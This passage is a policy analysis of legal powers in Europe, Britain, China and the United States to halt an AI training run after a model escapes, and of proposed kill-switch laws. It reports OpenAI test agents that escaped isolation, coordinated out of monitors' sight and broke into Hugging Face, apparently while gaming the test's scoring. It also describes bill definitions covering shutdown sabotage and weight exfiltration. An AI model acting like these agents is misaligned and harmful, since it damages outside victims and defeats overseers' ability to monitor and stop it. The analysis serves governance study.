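A developer would argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to it yet. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, interprets this exemption as covering both the main training run and post-training. The remedies in Article 93 support that interpretation, since they include withdrawing or recalling a model, which is possible only after the model has been supplied.

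The Commission takes a wider view of training. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and a company whose model poses a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle. A developer that expects to cross the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training ends. But the guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A duty to notify officials about a run also does not give them the power to stop it. The two texts are consistent if the Commission can hold a company responsible for careless training once the model is on sale but cannot intervene before then.

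The Commission would have a better case if the accident happened during further training of a model already on the market. Its guidelines treat all later development by the same company as part of that model's lifecycle, so after an evaluation it could ask the company to reduce the risk by pausing the work. Companies often keep improving released models through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in August 2026.

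Developers also use unreleased models in-house, for instance to write code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers whether the Act might cover such a model if the company has built it into an internal AI system, or if judges decide that using a model in the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. The paper also gives counterarguments, including a recital under which the duties apply once the model is on the market. The hypothetical developer was only testing its model, the activity that Article 2(8) most clearly exempts. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a model's escape from a test environment is not planned testing.

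### Emergency law in Europe

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024 would not help a government halt AI training, because it contains no power to stop an activity. The law, which began to apply in May 2026, is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis such as a pandemic. National ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, can declare an emergency for up to six months. The Commission can then ask companies about their capacity and ask them to put crisis orders first. The law also excludes semiconductors, which a separate law covers.

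National governments have more room to act, because the EU treaties leave national security to them and the AI Act does not cover most activity before a model is released. In Germany, state police laws have a general clause that lets officials take necessary measures against a concrete danger to public safety. An escaped model that was still attacking other companies would be a more obvious danger than the reactors that Hesse ordered shut in 2011.

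France offers a closer parallel for digital services. In May 2024, the government blocked TikTok for two weeks in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots there. It relied on a judge-made doctrine that exceptional circumstances can justify measures no statute provides for. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the block while it was in force, then ruled it unlawful in April 2025. The court accepted that the government could block the service briefly if nothing else was possible, but the government had set no end date and had not promised to lift the block once it found a narrower measure. A French order to halt AI training might likewise achieve its purpose long before a court ruled it unlawful.

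### Britain's emergency regulations

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* could be used to halt AI training with very little stretching of its terms. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A threat to human welfare must involve a listed harm, such as loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. The event can happen abroad. In the imaginary case the model has damaged property, so the dispute would be over whether the threatened damage is serious.

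Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; that new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it; and that the need is urgent. They can make new rules even if an existing law might work, as long as relying on that law would risk serious delay or they cannot find out in time whether it applies. American officials who are unsure what the word "allocate" covers have no similar exception.

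The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for him would cause serious delay. Within some limits, the regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could. They can prohibit "specified activities", let officials give written or spoken orders, and allow property to be taken or destroyed with or without compensation. A minister could use them to forbid training on a named cluster, let an official telephone the order to the cloud provider, and take custody of the checkpoints.

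The minister must also declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights. Judges can strike them down if they are not, because the law treats them as secondary legislation for that purpose.

The regulations lapse after 30 days. Ministers must present them to Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is due to be away for more than five days, it must return within five. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones run out, and each renewal lasts 30 days, according to Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's emergency guidance site. A long halt would therefore need repeated votes in Parliament, whereas an American emergency can continue without repeated votes in Congress.

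The penalties for breaking the regulations are light, at most three months in prison and a fine at the top of the standard scale for magistrates' courts. A rich developer might risk the fine, though its executives might not risk prison.

The larger obstacle may be ministers' reluctance to use the Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they instead closed businesses under public health law and a new Act of Parliament. A proposed power to shut down data centres would give them a more ordinary tool.

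### Investment screening

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives British ministers another power, but only over transactions in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. They can review such a transaction and, if it creates a national security risk, block it, undo it or attach conditions. Assets include equipment, source code and other valuable information. The Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones.

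A lease on specific chips might count, since it gives the developer the right to use them. The minister could then issue an interim order during the review, and anyone who broke it would face up to five years in prison. But interim orders are meant to stop the parties from undermining the review, and final orders must address a risk that arises from the deal. An accident caused by a faulty test has little to do with who leased the chips. The Act would fit better if a foreign company tried to buy the developer or a copy of its weights.

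These reviews can also be slow. In July 2021, Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took control of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. The government did not order it to sell most of its stake until November 2022.

### China's laws and its informal control

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public security. After an accident, local governments can restrict the use of equipment, close sites and suspend business activities that might spread the damage. That wording fits a halt order better than anything in the U.S. Defense Production Act. There is no public example of officials using the law against software, so its application to an escaped model is an inference from the text.

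China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major public security incident. Before the law existed, the government cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months after riots in July 2009. Such a restriction could slow the spread of an escaped model, but training could continue inside the data centre.

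China also controls which AI services reach the public. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this works much like a licence. However, the rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't cover the imaginary training run. The EU's Act probably wouldn't either.

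Informal control is likely to matter more than any of these laws. In November 2020 Chinese regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest. A state fund owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has a seat on its board. In September 2025 newspapers reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, although it published no order.

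There is no public record of Chinese officials telling a developer to stop a training run. They could very likely do it with a telephone call, because developers depend on officials for registration and often for access to chips. It is much less clear that they would, since Beijing treats AI as a national priority and local governments subsidise data centres. Foreigners would also struggle to tell whether a quiet halt had happened or was still in force.

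### The Dutch order to Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips in enormous numbers, many of them for cars. Parliament had passed the law early in the Cold War to keep essential goods available in an emergency, and no minister had used it this way before. The government said it had found serious failings in how Nexperia was run and feared that Europe could lose the company's production and know-how.

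The order did not stop the factories, but for up to a year it barred Nexperia from moving assets, technology or operations, or making important staff changes, without the minister's permission. On 1 October, at the request of Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. Within a week the court had also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The government did not announce its order until 12 October.

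China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China started granting exemptions in November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management.

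The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 is meant to keep goods available, so a minister who used it to stop a training run would have the same difficulty as an American official using the Defense Production Act. A ban on moving assets without permission, like the one in the Nexperia order, would still keep a developer's checkpoints in the country while officials found a better legal basis for a halt. Foreign retaliation limited the Nexperia order more than Dutch judges did, and a government that halted a foreign-owned developer could face the same response.

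### The five tests abroad

The table applies the tests to the same accident in each place. The entries on China's speed and durability are inferences.

| Power | Reach | Trigger | Speed | Durability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models on the market; probably not a first training run | Breach of the Act or a systemic risk | Days at best | Interim measures open to challenge | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
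| French or German emergency and police powers | Any site in the country | Exceptional circumstances or a concrete danger | Hours | Judges check that the order is proportionate | Police and courts |
| UK emergency regulations | Any activity in the UK | Threat of serious damage | Hours to a day | 30 days, renewable with Parliament's approval | Up to three months in prison |
| UK investment screening | Deals over companies and assets | Security risk from the deal | Days for an interim order; months for a decision | No fixed limit | Up to five years in prison |
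| Chinese emergency law and informal control | Any company in China | An accident, or none for an informal request | Hours | No realistic challenge | Officials' hold over the company |
| Dutch 1952 law | Suppliers of important goods | Threat to the supply | Immediate | Up to a year; 50 days in practice | Minister can block or reverse decisions |

### Halting runs where there are few

Most governments outside the United States would have few large training runs to stop. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch had identified, and China about 15 percent. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth as many as the imaginary cluster. A British order to stop training there would have almost no effect on the most capable models.

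European officials also have little influence over a training run in Texas. The Commission could threaten the developer's sales in Europe, but it would have to show a problem with the models on sale. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June directive exposed how little say Europe has in decisions about models it relies on. The Dutch government could restrict ASML's sales of chip-making machines, but that would affect future clusters, not one already running.

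Governments outside the United States could do more to keep the developer from restarting training on rented chips overseas, which an American export letter cannot easily prevent. A British minister could forbid that run within a day, and other governments could press their own data-centre companies to refuse it. These governments would need to know which cluster the developer had rented, so American officials would have to share their information on the first night.

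China's position is different because it has its own leading developers and enough chips to train competitive models. If it kept training them while American companies stopped, the political case for continuing the American halt would weaken every week.

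## What laws have been proposed to create a halt power in advance?

Most of the legal problems with a halt order come from relying on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. In 2026, US and UK lawmakers proposed emergency powers specifically for AI. Most of these proposals concern models already in use, so a government could still lack clear authority to stop a training run even if they passed.

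### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains the bill by noting that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face and that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law in June to deal with Anthropic's models.

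U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use it. The department would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so the developer would have to carry out the order.

A company is covered if it operates a system whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices, offers that technology to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. At the price assumed earlier, the hypothetical run would pass $100 million on its 21st day.

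The revenue condition is harder to apply because a model in training has earned nothing. If the developer already sells other large models, officials could argue that revenue from those counts. The developer would answer that the conditions apply to each system separately. A new company that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not meet the condition under either interpretation. Homeland Security could settle some of this by rule, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within 90 days and every year after that.

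The Secretary can act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. This includes unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It also includes the system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by obtaining its own weights without permission, counts even if it causes no harm. None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, or during "other structured testing".

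### Would an order reach training?

The Secretary may order action proportionate to the incident, which "may include" stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts, and shutting the system down. Government lawyers would argue that this power covers training, because "may include" leaves the list open and ending the training run is the natural way to shut down a half-trained model. They could also point to a clause about the rules the department must write, which mentions reducing a system's "compute allocation".

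The developer has the better argument. The word "training" does not appear in the bill, and the section's title refers to "deployment-corrections". Every listed action concerns running or using a model, and judges usually read an open list as covering only things of the same kind. The developer could also obey a shutdown order by stopping every running copy, then resume training from a stored checkpoint. The bill requires the developer to preserve the weights, which would make restarting easy.

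The drafters could fix this by adding a fifth action that stops all training of the system and its successors. The bill also contains no sentence preserving officials' existing powers, so passing it as written could weaken the case for a halt under the DPA.

The order would also go only to the covered company. The cloud provider in the imaginary case might be covered too if it sold access to large models, but the incident would not involve its system, so officials would still need another law to make it cut off the chips.

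### From the order to the court

A developer that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Courts usually treat a provision like this as the only way to challenge an order, so the developer would probably lose the chance to ask a district judge for a temporary restraining order. It could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order, but in April that court refused Anthropic's request to suspend its supply-chain designation.

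An order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would have to report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, about four times what the imaginary cluster costs to run. This fine is far larger than the DPA's $10,000, but the department could impose it only after notice and the chance of a hearing. The bill contains no prison terms, so executives would face less personal risk than under the DPA or IEEPA. If a developer refused to comply, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to go to court, and the main threat would then be contempt. Officials could use audits, operating data and site inspections to check a developer's claim that it had complied.

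### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face break-in

During an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a message board to exchange 70,000 messages and files over several days before anybody noticed, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face and got into its production systems, which it uses to serve customers. OpenAI later found that its models had also used publicly exposed login details to enter other online services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

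Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to this incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill may not cover it, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Without the exclusion for testing, the incident would probably qualify. The agents' message board could count as hiding their actions from monitoring. It is less clear that they were pursuing an unintended goal, since OpenAI had prompted its models to hack, though it had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. However, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, which was not the goal OpenAI intended.

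Government lawyers could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once it reached another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's systems were not one. OpenAI would reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The announcement from Lieu's office supports OpenAI's position, since it refers to incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. A judge could rule for either side, but the text favours OpenAI.

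The same problem would arise in the imaginary case, where a copy escapes while engineers are testing it. The department could not fix this by rule, because its power to update definitions does not extend to "covered incident". Congress had good reason to exclude ordinary tests, since red-teamers provoke bad behaviour every day and their successes should not each trigger a federal emergency. One added sentence could keep that exclusion but count an incident as soon as it affects computers outside the test.

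### The bill's chances

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government earlier that month that Congress could pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it does not, the bill lapses and he would have to reintroduce it.

He would be in a stronger position to do so. House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports incoming Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump could veto this one, so Lieu would still need Republican votes. Moran's support suggests that some Republicans may be willing. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed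 shutdown capability, although support for the idea may not carry over to a particular bill.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a rival bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as Lieu's. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would require developers of frontier models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. These duties would help officials understand an accident but would not give them the power to stop anything. The package the bill came from would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. That could have blocked a shutdown power like the one Governor Newsom wants, if the power applied to training. Trahan proposed in November to let states keep stronger rules, but nobody had published the new text by the 26th.

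### Britain's data-centre amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a different design as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Supporters came from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties.

*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

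The power to shut down a building is blunt, but it avoids the main weakness of the American bill. The data-centre operator must obey regardless of what its customer thinks, and nobody has to decide whether "shut down" includes training, because everything in the building stops. Sobel's amendment would also require operators of data centres used for training to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and fix its cause before reopening. No American power has a similar condition for restarting.

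Even so, the amendment would probably not cover the imaginary run. The AI system that causes the emergency must be one "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the text defines that phrase to mean that the system is available to many people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A model in training is not available to either. If a released model caused the emergency, though, a minister could close the data centre and stop any training inside it.

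The government did not endorse the amendment, Computer Weekly reported, and the Commons evidently passed the bill without it. In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government has since rejected a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

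Instead, ministers added powers of their own. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes government clauses that would let a minister order a company providing an essential service to stop using a supplier's products, or disable them, if national security required it. A minister could use this power to remove a dangerous model from a power company's control room. It is poorly suited to halting a training run, because the developer is the data centre's customer, not its supplier. On 19 October the government also tabled a clause on AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A critical opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), describes the clause as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models,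 with sanctions for those that refuse. By late October the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments.

### Licences, tests and bans

Other proposals would control AI development before an accident. The one that came closest to creating a power to halt AI training was a model bill published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. It would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced systems and let officials suspend AI work in an emergency, up to a general moratorium. A regulator that could suspend licences could act as quickly as the Interior Department did over offshore drilling. The bill appears never to have had a sponsor in Congress.

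Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers of the largest models take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without doing so. Training could continue, but officials would know much more about the model if something went wrong. Under the bill, the department would also suggest long-term options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill does not appear to have left committee.

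Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2026 also covers only deployment, not training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of a model that poses catastrophic risks. Amodei told ABC News that he wanted the government to be able to do this "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). ABC published the interview the day before the Fable-Mythos directive.

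Anthropic's detailed plan, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), would cover developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a company with billions in funding and no sales, which Lieu's bill would miss. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required tests, hired an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant catastrophic risk. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework remains one company's proposal, and it would cover Anthropic itself.

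The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not block a release. It also notes that policymakers have yet to build most of the institutions OpenAI's plan would depend on. The same is true of Anthropic's plan.

Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage British security by making the authorities ineffective. The bill would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building such a system, so it might cover large training runs. More than 70 members of the two Houses backed it, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The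 bill was due for a second reading on 13 November, but bills without government support rarely become law.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban, along with a moratorium on developing the technology until safety rules exist. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Such a law would give a halt the clear congressional authority that every older statute lacks. But Congress would first have to accept a general prohibition, which is much harder to pass than an emergency power.

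### Choices in designing the power

The table sets out how the three most detailed proposals deal with the main choices.

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed incidents outside testing | AI compromises an important network and creates a catastrophic risk | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of serious risk |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary | Secretary of State | An agency, possibly only through a court |
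| Time limit | None | None, but a report to Parliament within seven days | Urgent measures could lapse unless a court upholds them |
| Review | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | High Court, if officials step in to enforce the rules | Fast-track judicial review |
| Compensation | None | High Court can order it | Not mentioned |
| Unreleased model in training | Doubtful | Only if its data centre closes over a released model | No |

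A trigger based on harm is easy to defend in court but slow, because nobody can add up $100 million of damage overnight. A trigger based on behaviour is faster but vaguer. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could, read literally, cover an assistant that deletes a file without being asked. A better trigger for an emergency halt would be a model entering other people's computers without permission. The victims' records could establish this within hours, and the trigger would cover both Hugging Face and the imaginary accident.

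Homeland Security's cyber agency, which would advise the Secretary under Lieu's bill, knows how to respond to hackers but has little experience with training runs. The bill also requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Anthropic suggests that an agency might normally have to sue for a remedy, but could act first if catastrophe were imminent. The measure would then lapse after a set period unless a judge confirmed it. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the order lasts until the developer persuades a court to end it. Limiting a halt to ten or fourteen days would give the government time to gather evidence without letting it keep the chips idle on an accusation alone.

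If the Treasury always compensated developers for a halt, officials might hesitate over a real danger, and a careless developer would be paid for a halt it had caused. If it never did, a false alarm would cost the government nothing. Sobel's approach of letting a judge decide seems the most sensible, since the judge could compensate a developer whose model turned out to be harmless. On the earlier estimate, a 60-day halt of the imaginary run would cost the Treasury at most about $288 million, which is small compared with the damage the power is meant to prevent.

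### Objections

The most serious worry is that officials would use the power against companies they dislike. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic gives developers reason to fear this. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could call minor misbehaviour a loss of control and threaten fines of $20 million a day.

Supporters reply that officials already have powerful tools with fewer safeguards, as June's unexplained export letter showed. Lieu says his bill would give the government "clear authority and process". Unlike that letter, an order under the bill would have to be proportionate and based on a finding that a listed incident had occurred, and a court could examine both. This reply is only partly convincing, because officials who found the new process inconvenient could still use an export letter. Anthropic's framework answers the worry better by limiting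 the agency to listed violations and requiring it to treat models of similar ability alike. Congress could adopt both rules and also forbid officials to use export law for a purely domestic halt.

False alarms are likely too. Officials will often have to decide before they understand what happened, and in June the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether the jailbreak was serious. The drafters address this with a graduated response, in which a company might first slow a system down or switch off one ability. This matters most for released models, since hospitals or power companies may rely on them. The bill also directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to an earlier version. Mistakenly halting a training run does less harm because no customer loses a service.

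People who defend computer systems also use AI, and Smith argues that Britain cannot risk delays in getting the best models. She points to a flaw that somebody found in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts say runs 70 percent of websites. She also cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures are about ordinary regulatory friction, not emergency shutdowns, but a company might well avoid a country whose ministers could close its data centre. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, thinks instead that developers that can stop their agents will win customers in risky markets that competitors cannot enter. There is little evidence yet for either claim. A halt to training would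 delay the next model for defenders but leave them the tools they already have.

The hardest objection to answer is that rivals abroad would carry on. Mondaq's account of the British debate concludes that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when to use it. Most of the models people in Britain use also run on computers elsewhere, so closing a British data centre would not stop them. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, accepts that a ban in one country is not enough. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes that the United States and its allies seek agreements with other countries, including China, and deter any that refuse.

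His answer depends on treaties that do not exist, which is a weakness in the case for a permanent ban but matters much less for a short halt after an accident. A developer that stops for two weeks to secure an escaped model loses some of its lead, but a Chinese rival probably gains no more from that than it did from the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic chose in August. The objection gets stronger the longer the order lasts, which is another reason to write an expiry date into the law.
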